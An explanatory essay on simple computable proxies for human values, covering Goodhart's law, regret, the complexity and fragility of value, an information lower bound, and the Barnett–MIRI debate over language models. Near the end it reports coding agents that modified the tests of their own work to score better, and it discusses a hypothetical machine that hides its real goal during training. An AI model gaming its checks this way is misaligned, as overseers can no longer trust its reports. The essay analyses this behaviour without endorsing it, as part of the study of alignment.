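# Simple computable objectives as stand-ins for complex human values

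## What a simple stand-in for human values is

Governments want schools to educate children, and they judge schools largely by test scores. Education includes much that no test measures, such as curiosity or the ability to understand a difficult book ten years after leaving school. But a test score is a single number that arrives within weeks and can be compared across thousands of schools, so governments use it as a stand-in for education. Such substitutions are common. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare and citation counts for good research.

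In artificial intelligence, simple stand-ins for human values are hard to avoid. A machine that searches for the best plan or answer needs a computable function to compare candidates, and nobody knows how to write down everything people care about as such a function. The designer therefore writes or trains a simpler one, and the machine looks for whatever scores highest on it.

Test scores show the trouble this can cause. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were therefore bogus, because parents care about whether their children can read. In Texas, where minority students had gained much more on the state test than on the national one, *What Do Test Scores in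 Texas Tell Us?*, a study by the American policy institute RAND, raised serious questions about whether the gains were valid. The national assessment is also only a test, but it serves as a check because schools have little to gain from drilling pupils for it. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use theories of score inflation to predict that scores should rise faster on state tests than on the national one, particularly in the first years of a new testing programme.

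### The true value function and the proxy

The *true value function* rates outcomes as the people concerned would rate them on reflection. A *proxy* is a computable function used in its place. Neth calls these true and proxy utility, and describes an outcome as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the world that affects how good things are. The true function depends on the whole list and can be arbitrarily complicated, so it can include concerns such as fairness.

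The true function gives meaning to the claim that a proxy has got something wrong, even if nobody can write the function down. There need not be one correct set of numbers. Multiplying every rating by ten and adding four preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so decision theorists ordinarily treat the two versions as equivalent. Where the features include the well-being of different people, the true function already contains an answer to how much one person's well-being counts against another's, a hard question that Neth deliberately leaves open.

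The term "value function" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. It gives the total future reward that a system can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) uses the term this way. Such a forecast can be perfectly accurate even if the reward measures nothing that anybody wants. The reward function is the part of reinforcement learning that corresponds to a proxy, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends thinking of it as one in most practical cases.

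### Three meanings of “simple”

A function may be simple because it has a small *description length*, which is the number of bits needed to write it down. For example, “count the published papers” has a very small description length.

A stand-in may also be simple because scoring an outcome with it takes little computation, measurement or human time. This sense matters most in Neth's account, where people resort to proxies because some relevant features take too many resources to measure or can't be measured at all.

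A stand-in may also be simple because it takes few human judgements to fit. Suppose a patient's welfare were a weighted sum of freedom from pain and length of life. One honest answer about how many months of life she would give up to be rid of a given amount of pain would fix the ratio of the two weights, which is all we need to know about them to rank treatments. A reward model, which is trained to score outputs in imitation of human or other judgements, has far more to fit and usually needs far more answers.

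A proxy can be simple in one of these ways and not in the others. A neural network with a billion parameters, at sixteen bits each, takes about two gigabytes to write down, yet a modern graphics processor can run it on a page of text in well under a second. The function that rates each outcome as people would rate it after a century of thought can be defined in one line of English, without collecting a single human judgement, but nobody can compute it, because the century of thought has not taken place and no known program simulates it. The line is short partly because readers of English already know what "people" and "thought" mean, and a definition that spelled these out for a machine would be much longer. The patient's weighted sum needs one judgement to fit but perhaps decades to evaluate, since the doctor has to wait to learn how long she lives. Calling a proxy simple is therefore not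 very informative until one knows whether the designer was trying to reduce its length, its evaluation time or the number of human judgements it needs.

A table of random numbers can be very long and have nothing to do with human values. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore measures how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward function, which is zero for the random table, rather than how long the proxy is.

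### Kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes proxies by how they differ from the true function. A *subset proxy* leaves out some of the features that true value depends on. Someone who judges her health by her daily steps is using a subset proxy, because health also depends on sleep, diet and blood pressure, which a pedometer doesn't measure.

A *tradeoff proxy* includes every feature that matters but gives them the wrong relative weights. In Neth's example, the true function is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights, so people use the sum x + y. Someone looking for a flat might do this by scoring each one out of ten for quiet and for the journey to work, then adding the scores. Suppose quiet matters three times as much to him as the journey. A flat that scores 8 for quiet and 3 for the journey is then worth 3 × 8 + 3 = 27 to him, and one that scores 5 and 7 is worth 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The unweighted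 sums are 11 and 12, so he chooses the second flat even though the first is better for him.

A *correlated proxy* rises and falls with true value in ordinary conditions but is not part of it. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using one. The queue doesn't make the food better, and a restaurateur who noticed how visitors choose could pay people to stand in it.

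Real measures often combine subset and correlated proxies. A reading test is partly a subset proxy, since being able to read is one of the aims of education. It is also partly a correlated proxy, because knowing the answers to this year's questions has almost no value in itself but normally accompanies being able to read. Drilling pupils on likely questions raises their scores through the correlated part without improving their reading.

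### Fidelity and regret

*Fidelity* is how closely a proxy agrees with the true value function. We can measure it by averaging the agreement over many outcomes, or by looking only at the true value of the outcome the proxy ranks highest. The usual measure for the second approach is *regret*, the true value of the best available outcome minus that of the outcome chosen. Neth calls this "ideal proxy loss". A proxy can do very well on average agreement but very badly on regret, even with only five options.

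| Option | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 10 |

The proxy gives the correct value for four of the five options. But a machine that maximises it chooses E, the worst option, so the regret is 9 − 0 = 9, the maximum possible here.

Ordinary experience would also give little warning. If E turns up once in a thousand cases, the average error is a hundredth of a point, and an auditor who checked a hundred random cases would find no error about nine times in ten. But the machine takes E whenever it is available, rather than drawing cases at random. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) formally states the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and true value in some reference set of outcomes does not imply that the policy with the highest expected proxy score also has the highest expected true value.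 The correlation describes outcomes as they happen to occur, not the outcomes each policy would bring about.

What does the damage in the example is that the error is an overestimate. Buckman and colleagues proved a bound on regret that holds for any set of options, and with a little algebra it comes to this:

regret ≤ (true value of the best option − highest proxy score) + largest overestimate

For the table above, the right-hand side is (9 − 10) + 10 = 9, so the regret equals the bound. Now suppose the proxy makes an error of the same size in the other direction, scoring option A at −1 instead of 9, and scores all the others correctly, including E. The machine chooses B, and the regret is only 2. Underestimates do harm only when the proxy underrates the best options and no other option is nearly as good, but Buckman and colleagues point out that even one large overestimate, of any option,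 can produce significant regret. The bound assumes that the proxy and the true value are in the same units, which test points and education are not. Regret doesn't require this assumption, because the proxy affects it only by determining which option the machine picks.

Regret is a demanding standard because it compares the choice with the best one available. Neth also compares the choice with the status quo. If the status quo is D and a proxy leads to B, the regret is 2, but the outcome is still an improvement of 4, and most people would be glad of the proxy. Finding out the true function and maximising it is worthwhile if the value lost in finding it out is no greater than the regret avoided.

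### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

How much a proxy's errors matter depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a system selects for outcomes that score high on the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models this pressure by keeping only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score and shrinking that fraction towards zero. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* represents it with an adjustable parameter, and lowering that parameter amounts to tightening the constraints on the system.

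Suppose we choose at random from a shrinking fraction of the five options, keeping those with the highest proxy scores. The average true value is 4.8 with all five options, 5.25 with the top four (E, A, B and C) and 5.33 with the top three. It then drops to 4.5 with the top two and 0 with only the top one. Selecting by this flawed proxy helps up to a point and then hurts, but anyone who had stopped at the top three would have seen only improvement. *Proxy failure* means that further increases in the proxy lower true value, and several theorems give conditions under which it must occur. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of breakdown as especially frightening, because weak optimisation may give no sign of it and strong optimisation may then cause it.

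This problem is popularly known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to it is in a paper he wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. As Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks had each targeted the measure of the money supply that seemed most stably related to incomes and inflation, and the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had picked. He originally wrote that any pattern found in statistics tends to collapse “once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes”. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: “When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.” Goodhart meant his own line as a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation, and nobody can work out from either wording how much pressure a given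 measure will withstand.

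## How much information a faithful description of human values needs

A designer who worries about Goodhart's law could try to write a proxy that leaves nothing out. Whether that is practical depends on how long the proxy has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for about twenty years that it has to be very long. He wrote most of the AI safety articles in the online encyclopedia Arbital, and its article *Complexity of value* states the thesis in terms of algorithmic complexity.

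### The complexity thesis

The algorithmic complexity of a function, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long programs, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. A function that adds up a list of numbers has very low complexity, while one that ranks a million photographs in a random order has high complexity, because no program for it can be much shorter than one that stores the whole order.

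Yudkowsky's thesis is that any program that rates outcomes well enough for a powerful machine to maximise safely must contain a lot of information. According to Arbital, this doesn't apply to instructions that refer the machine to people's wishes, such as "find out what they want and do that", which may be quite short. It also doesn't apply to programs that nobody could acceptably run. For example, a short program might in principle pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way.

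Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated the thesis with a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can make a wish that comes true exactly as you word it. You wish for her to be farther from the centre of the building. An explosion that threw her through the wall would grant the wish and kill her. You could add that she must be alive, but she might still be terribly burned, so you would have to specify her health too. You would also have to mention the neighbours, the firefighters and anything else you would be sorry to lose. A firefighter doesn't need such a list, because he already knows and cares about most of what it would contain. In Yudkowsky's view, the full list would need a finite but substantial amount of information to cover every judgement you would make about how the rescue might go.

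The simplest argument for the thesis is that people value many things for their own sake. Arbital quotes a list by the American philosopher William Frankena that includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Treating some items as means to others would shorten the list but could lose those items. Freedom usually makes people happier, so a weak machine built only to maximize happiness might also give people freedom. A very powerful one could produce more happiness by making a large number of brains and fixing each of them at maximum happiness, without giving anyone freedom. Shortening the list would also save little information, because most of the information would go into definitions, such as a rule that separates friendship from a well-acted imitation of it.

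Arbital also uses a counting argument to conclude that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to one elegant principle to fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of them to pleasure did. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, because there are too few shorter programs to describe them all. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ can have a description of 990 bytes, which is 80 bits shorter. But this reasoning applies to strings drawn at random, and human values were not drawn at random. The first billion digits of π would pass most tests for randomness, yet a short program prints them. So the counting argument is a reason to distrust any particular proposal for a simple formula, but it doesn't establish how complex human values are.

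Another argument compares values with factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped human reasoning on questions such as where to find fruit. People could later use the same reasoning to work out how the planets move because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, apply to both questions. Yudkowsky thinks that no such small set of principles underlies values. If he is right, a machine that has learned to handle several kinds of moral problem may still get a very different kind wrong. Language models have since provided some evidence about this prediction.

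### The fragility thesis

Arbital adds a separate claim to the complexity thesis, that value is fragile. Complexity alone wouldn't make an almost complete description dangerous. But if value is fragile and an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it, since the missing bytes might be the ones that required somebody to be conscious of the happiness.

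A complex thing need not be fragile, and a simple thing can be. A supermarket's price list runs to thousands of lines, yet one wrong price costs the shop very little, while a safe's combination is only a few digits long and one wrong digit makes it useless. Whether human values are fragile depends largely on how their components combine. Suppose a good life has twenty components, each scored from 0 to 1. If the scores are added, a machine that ignores one component loses at most a twentieth of the maximum total. If they are multiplied, a single zero makes the product zero. Consciousness seems to multiply, since an unconscious being gets nothing from its friendships or its knowledge. Adventure seems closer to adding, since many people live well with very little of it. The worry about fragility also depends on a powerful machine driving the ignored components to zero rather than leaving them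 where they are, and there are formal results on when this would happen.

The example of the missing bytes is persuasive partly because Yudkowsky chose which bytes to remove. Any two people's values probably differ in far more than 5 per cent of the details, yet most of us wouldn't expect a world arranged by a thoughtful neighbour to be worthless, though we can't be sure because no neighbour has ever had that much power. It is also unclear what counts as a small error. Changing one byte of an ordinary computer program often makes it crash, whereas changing one byte among the billions in a neural network usually has no visible effect, so the same function could be fragile in one format and robust in the other.

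*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues instead that safety depends mainly on an AI rejecting options for "rogue" behaviour, such as escaping human control, which it can do without wanting the same long-term future as we do. The AI's motives needn't be especially human in structure, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. If this is correct, designers don't need all 1,000 bytes. They do need a description of rogue behaviour that holds up against a very capable system, and nobody has established how long that would be. The essay also acknowledges that it leaves some standard concerns about this approach unanswered.

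### Whether there is one scale to describe

Both theses presuppose that there is a single function to describe, and many philosophers doubt this. They think some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A woman might have to choose between life as a nurse near her family and life as a marine biologist abroad, and judge that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year would make nursing better, but she may reasonably judge that neither is better even then. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. No assignment of single numbers can reproduce it, because if neither life is better, both must get the same number, and nursing with the extra £500 must then get a higher number than marine biology.

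A person could care about twenty separate things and still have a definite exchange rate for each pair, so Frankena's list doesn't establish incommensurability. Some philosophers reply that the woman just doesn't know which life is better. But if values really are incommensurable, there is no true value function for a proxy to approximate.

We could then replace the single function with a set of functions, and count one option as better than another only if every function in the set rates it higher. A set like this can reproduce any consistent partial ranking of a finite list of options. A machine that maximised just one of the functions would never choose an option when a better one was available, because the worse option would score lower on every function, including the one in use. So incommensurability needn't make maximisation impossible, and it may even reduce the information needed,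 since any function in the set would do. But choosing one function settles questions that people regard as open. If the functions differ over how much one person's freedom counts against another's comfort, picking one is a political decision. Regret also loses its exact meaning, because the size of the gap between two options depends on which function is used to measure it.

### A lower bound on the information

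The arguments for complexity give no figure for how many bits would be enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove a lower bound. It applies to the information that a proxy carries about the true reward, meaning how far the proxy reduces uncertainty about it. Any message from which a machine builds the proxy must be at least that long. The bound is:

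information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold, baseline)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two numbers t and b between 0 and 1, it is:

KL(t, b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

The baseline describes how well a very capable machine would do if it maximised an objective that had nothing to do with human values. It equals the average true reward plus half the standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero, because such a machine would rearrange the world into something people would hardly recognise. A machine with no skill would do better. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The threshold lies between these two levels, and anything below it counts as a catastrophe. The KL term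 is therefore large when good outcomes are rare and the designer insists on a high average.

Attainability is the chance that a capable machine could bring about an outcome, averaged over all the ways the world might turn out. The formula uses the value for the most attainable outcome. Attainability matters because the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. If the outcome the proxy ranks first turns out to be impossible, the one it ranks next has to be safe, and so on down the list. Dividing by attainability gives roughly the number of safe outcomes the list needs.

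For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL term is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information about the true reward.

A special case explains why the two factors multiply. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and chance decides which group is attainable. The machine learns which group it is and picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know the group in advance, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome highest in about a million separate groups. Raising the chance that a group's top-ranked outcome is safe from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits of information about that group. The groups are independent,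 so information about one doesn't help with another, and the total is at least 2.33 million bits. Concentrating on half the groups doesn't reduce the total. Making a top-ranked outcome certain to be safe takes log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, so reaching the same average this way takes about 3.3 million bits.

In modern computing, 2.33 million bits is very little, about 291 kilobytes, or the size of a 50,000-word novel in plain text. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. They describe a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software, where an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. One such record might take up terabytes, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of them.

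However, the KL term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not with the length of an outcome's description. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about ten bits, even if each outcome filled a terabyte. For the term to reach a terabyte, fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of eight trillion would have to be safe. Safe outcomes may be that rare, since most conceivable data logs are noise, but the paper gives no estimate.

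### Testing the assumptions

The theorem requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent of each other. A machine that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would then learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. A reward function like that is a table of random numbers, and no short program can reproduce it. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that human values are complex, because its assumptions already include much of that complexity. If the designer knew instead that the true function was one of 1,024 candidates, ten bits would identify it, no matter how unlikely any single outcome was to be attainable.

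A second theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* allows some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound keeps the same form, with the attainability of a cell replacing that of an outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not lower the bound much. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.33 million bits.

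But equally good outcomes may not be possible in the same circumstances. Suppose each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and a cell is attainable if any outcome in it is.

| Outcomes in each cell | Chance that the cell is attainable | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.33 million bits |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 2,330 bits |
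| 10,000,000 | almost certain | about 2.33 bits |

The answer changes by a factor of a million depending on an assumption that nobody has checked. Real cases probably lie between the extremes. A grid that runs for a year without a blackout could produce an astronomical number of different logs, and it would be odd if one being impossible meant that all of them were. But they share some requirements, such as enough fuel.

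The theorem also requires the true rewards to be independent of what is attainable. People have spent thousands of years building houses, hospitals and courts to make outcomes they like easier to reach, so independence is doubtful for modest plans, although a machine with much greater abilities would have options that nobody had prepared for.

The lower bound also holds only if the designer fixes the proxy once, before the machine learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could do better by asking questions as it went along. In the special case above, a designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need a good favourite only in that group, and the lower bound would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. The bound is also limited to machines that maximise the proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy with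 very little information can be useful if the machine's capabilities are limited enough.

Pretraining text should count among the bits supplied, though this is harder to decide. Developers often build reward models from language models, which first learn to predict human writing. That writing contains a great deal of information about what people value, and the theorem's definition of information includes bits from any source, not just the designer. Training sets now contain trillions of words, so even if only a tiny part concerned human values, it could be many times larger than 291 kilobytes.

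But text also describes the world, so training a proxy on it breaks another of the theorem's conditions, that the proxy contain no information about the environment except through the true reward. Such a proxy needs no bits to rank outcomes that physics rules out. One could restore the condition by treating the text as background that everyone has before the designer's message begins. But then even an objective built without human feedback might reflect some human concerns, which would raise the baseline. If the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.4, the KL term would fall from 2.33 bits to 0.03, and the bound would fall from 2.33 million bits to about 29,000. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces, but pretraining makes that claim hard to accept without further argument.

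### Barnett's argument about language models

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), written a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely removed the difficulty of describing human values. GPT-4 usually gave a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor model about any outcome and use the answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

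Barnett distinguished this from the claim that AI understands human values. A system might understand them perfectly but give deceptive answers about them, or no answers at all. GPT-4's ratings were available as output, so a programmer could use them in another program. The representation was therefore explicit, and it took little computation. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that his argument solved the problem of making a machine pursue them.

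A commenter on Barnett's post summarised the argument by saying that the message that points to roughly human values is now very short, because it need only tell a program to call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer can consult a language model at every step and give it the whole context, whereas a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision.

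The short message works only because the model's weights already contain the long description. Barnett's observation is therefore compatible with the complexity thesis, which never ruled out learning values from data. Barnett himself concluded that the thesis gives a reason to learn values rather than write them by hand, but little reason to think alignment is hard. Arbital had gone further, warning that training data might leave some of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, which would be very bad if values are fragile.

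### What MIRI had claimed

Much of the dispute that followed was about what MIRI's researchers had previously believed. Barnett had written that they should now consider alignment easier than they had before. Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished getting something into a machine's predictions, which he considered straightforward in theory, from getting it into the machine's preferences, which he considered hard. In his view, complexity mattered because it increased how much had to go into the preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In a note he has since added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he denies that he ever thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand.

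Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of this, and his post does disclaim it. He claimed that MIRI had also expected the function to be difficult to write down. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Another participant argued that MIRI had expected machines to understand human concepts only at about the time they became superintelligent, too late to be of use. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language ability so early. But he rejected the inference that they had considered language a major part of the alignment problem, and called the evidence for it extremely tenuous.

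Several of the documents that Barnett quotes treat specifying the objective as a serious problem, which supports his narrow point. The documents also support Yudkowsky, because MIRI's 2017 technical agenda had already warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals might not pursue them. Barnett himself thought that MIRI's current arguments mattered much more than its arguments from ten years earlier.

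### Knowing values and pursuing them

Bensinger argued in the discussion that knowledge should come more easily than motivation. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, he wrote, because a defect in reasoning about one subject tends to spoil its predictions about others. But a machine can be just as good at astrophysics without caring about human welfare. Training for general competence therefore corrects a machine's beliefs but not its values.

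A participant who writes as 1a3orn replied that developers decide which errors training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of a machine whose programmers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose its actual goal is to calculate digits of π, but it believes that producing diamonds is the best way to achieve that, perhaps because it has guessed what its programmers want. It behaves exactly as they hope, so training has nothing to correct. 1a3orn replied that feedback becomes finer as a machine improves, and that a system acquires only the motives that training reinforces. That is a good answer for faults that appear in behaviour during training, but the machine in Bensinger's example shows no such fault.

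Another comment in the thread connects this with description length. On this view, the relevant measure is the number of bits needed to specify a goal to a machine that already has a detailed model of the world. A better model shortens the description of human values, but it equally shortens the description of other goals, such as saying whatever earns a high rating. The result of training depends on which goal is simplest among those that fit the training data, so a short description of human values isn't enough if a rival goal has a shorter one.

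Yudkowsky also doubted that everyday morality was the right thing to take from a language model. He wanted powerful machines to have properties such as corrigibility (accepting correction from people), and he thought the training text lacked these because humans don't have such values. Someone replied that people write about these properties, so the text contains the concepts even if it lacks the motives.

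Using GPT-4 as a value function has a more basic difficulty. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary questions, so it concerns average fidelity and provides little evidence about GPT-4's largest overestimates, which a strong optimiser would find. One of Barnett's critics similarly demanded that a system's concern for people survive much greater optimisation pressure. Ordinary judgement also falls short of the reflective judgement behind the true value function. Another critic pointed out that a better language model would only predict more accurately what people say, and that someone must specify what "wiser" means before asking it what wiser versions of us would want.

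### Whether simple rewards and learning are enough

Human development suggests a different way to avoid a long description. Most children grow up to care about roughly the same things as the people around them, though nobody programs them with a full account of adult values. Perhaps evolution supplied a few simple rewards, such as food, warmth and company, and children learn the rest. The genome limits how much can be innate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with values.

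A commenter on Barnett's post argued that AI developers play the role of the brain's innate reward system, but with better tools, because they can read and change everything inside a neural network. The commenter also held that the brain's reward system makes few errors and no very severe ones. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. But following that advice requires someone to recognise bad actions, including those that look good to the person giving the reward, so much of the original problem remains.

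*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses how much of a creature's complexity comes from its surroundings. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. Such an animal needs more innate machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also needs a sensor for cold and a connection from that sensor to coat growth. Yudkowsky said it would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the animal is simple and that the cold supplied the information about fur. Similarly, a child who learns kindness from kind parents may need elaborate innate equipment to do so.

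Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of AI that works like the brain, developed a related objection in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He agrees that people learn most of what is in their heads, and that a much smaller system in the hypothalamus and brainstem supplies the rewards. But those rewards include the ones behind compassion and the desire for approval, and nobody understands them well enough to write them as code, even if the code would fit on a compact disc. Byrnes also doubts that a good upbringing could replace them. A machine raised in a loving family but lacking human social instincts might learn a lot about kindness without wanting to be kind. Psychopaths are some evidence for this, since they grow up among the same customs as everyone else.

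### What newer models have changed

Barnett returned to his argument a year later and still agreed with it, although he regretted the wording. He recalled that around 2015, people who worried about AI imagined a machine that would follow a badly worded goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually follow instructions as the user intended, so he thought the older worry was misguided for current systems. Developers have also begun to do roughly what he predicted. Marklund and colleagues list, among the ordinary sources of a reward function, a written constitution that calls for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The designers write a few pages, and in practice a language model applies them to each case, using what it learned in training to fill in the rest of the description.

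This weakens the prediction that moral judgement would generalise badly from familiar problems to new ones, at least for problems that people can still check. However, newer models also work as agents, and in that role they sometimes pursue the measure instead of the purpose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites reports of coding agents that modified the tests of their own work to score better. Most current models can explain why changing a test doesn't fix a bug, so they probably don't do this out of ignorance. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had described this gap between knowing the purpose and pursuing it. But these agents were trained with rewards for passing tests, so we can learn little from their behaviour about what would happen if the reward came from the model's own judgement of good work. To find out, researchers would have to let a strong optimiser search for what a language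 model rates most highly, and then have people examine the results.

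## The costs that push designers towards simple functions

Even with a faithful description of human values, a designer would still have to apply it to every outcome the machine considers. A person judging one answer a minute would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, to judge a million answers.

### Scoring each outcome

Hiring more judges reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. With a hundred judges, a company could have its million judgements in about a month, but in reinforcement learning they can't all be made at once. The system produces some answers, receives scores for them, changes slightly and produces new answers. Nobody can score the new answers in advance, because they depend on the earlier scores. Suppose training takes 10,000 rounds of 100 answers each. If a hundred judges are on duty round the clock and each answer takes a minute to score,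 the scoring takes a week. If the answers are computer programs that each take a day to review, it takes 27 years, however many judges the company hires.

Training that involves scoring a million answers needs an automatic score, which can get through them in under three hours if each takes a hundredth of a second. People then spend their time building or checking the score. Van Roy (2025) warns in *Reward Learning* that even this can take too much time for complicated tasks, because people have to compare long records of behaviour. One of his suggestions is to have an AI make each comparison and briefly explain it, so that a person only has to agree or disagree.

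Fast scoring also increases the optimisation pressure. In 1,000 minutes, a careful reader can compare 1,000 answers, while a computer using the automatic score can compare six million. The best of six million is a much more extreme choice than the best of 1,000. So designers who accept a less faithful score to save time also tend to use it in a way that exposes its errors.

### Looking ahead in chess

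Some outcomes take a lot of computation to score because their value depends on what happens afterwards. The American mathematician Claude Shannon faced this problem in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He noted that with perfect play every position is won for White, drawn or won for Black. An exact function would therefore need only the three values +1, 0 and −1. Some games have an exact function that is easy to compute. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing.

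Nobody knows a shortcut like this for chess. Shannon reckoned that a typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed a rough estimate, and gave this example:

estimate = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

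Each quantity is White's number minus Black's. A weak pawn is one that is doubled, backward or isolated, and a pawn with two of these faults counts twice. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, said many other terms should be added, and thought any chess principle probably had counterexamples.

The formula is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White's queen takes a pawn that another pawn protects. White is a pawn up, so the estimate rises by 1, but Black will take the queen and the estimate will fall by 9. Shannon proposed searching ahead to a quiet position and applying the formula there. For each of White's moves, the machine finds the reply that leaves White with the lowest estimate, then chooses the move whose lowest estimate is highest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave estimates of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays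 the first.

Search works as a correction because the rules determine which position follows each move and every game ends in a result the machine can recognise. Deeper search replaces more of the guesses with known results. Programmers can also use game results to test the weights. If they suspect that bishops are worth more than 3, they can change the number, play thousands of games and see whether the program wins more often. Most of the strongest chess programs now use neural networks instead of hand-written weights, and game results can be used to train these too.

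Van Roy points out that a chess player's true reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Shannon's formula is a forecast of that reward. With human values, the designer lacks the reward itself. If a machine that plans school policy to maximise test scores searches ten years ahead instead of one, it can predict more accurately which policy will produce the highest scores in ten years. But it will never reach a position that counts as "educated" by rule, as a checkmate counts as a win. Deeper search corrects errors in forecasting test scores, but it doesn't reduce the difference between test scores and education.

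Some human purposes have a recognisable result. We can find out whether a bridge stood for fifty years or whether a patient was alive five years after an operation. A designer can use these results to correct forecasts, roughly as in chess. But the correction is much slower, and nobody can replay a patient's life ten thousand times with different weights.

### Rewarding the steps towards a goal

When the result is far off and hard to predict, designers often reward steps that usually lead to it. Rewarding steps also speeds up training, because a machine that gets no feedback until the end has trouble learning which of its actions helped. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this second reason and shows how badly rewarding steps can go wrong.

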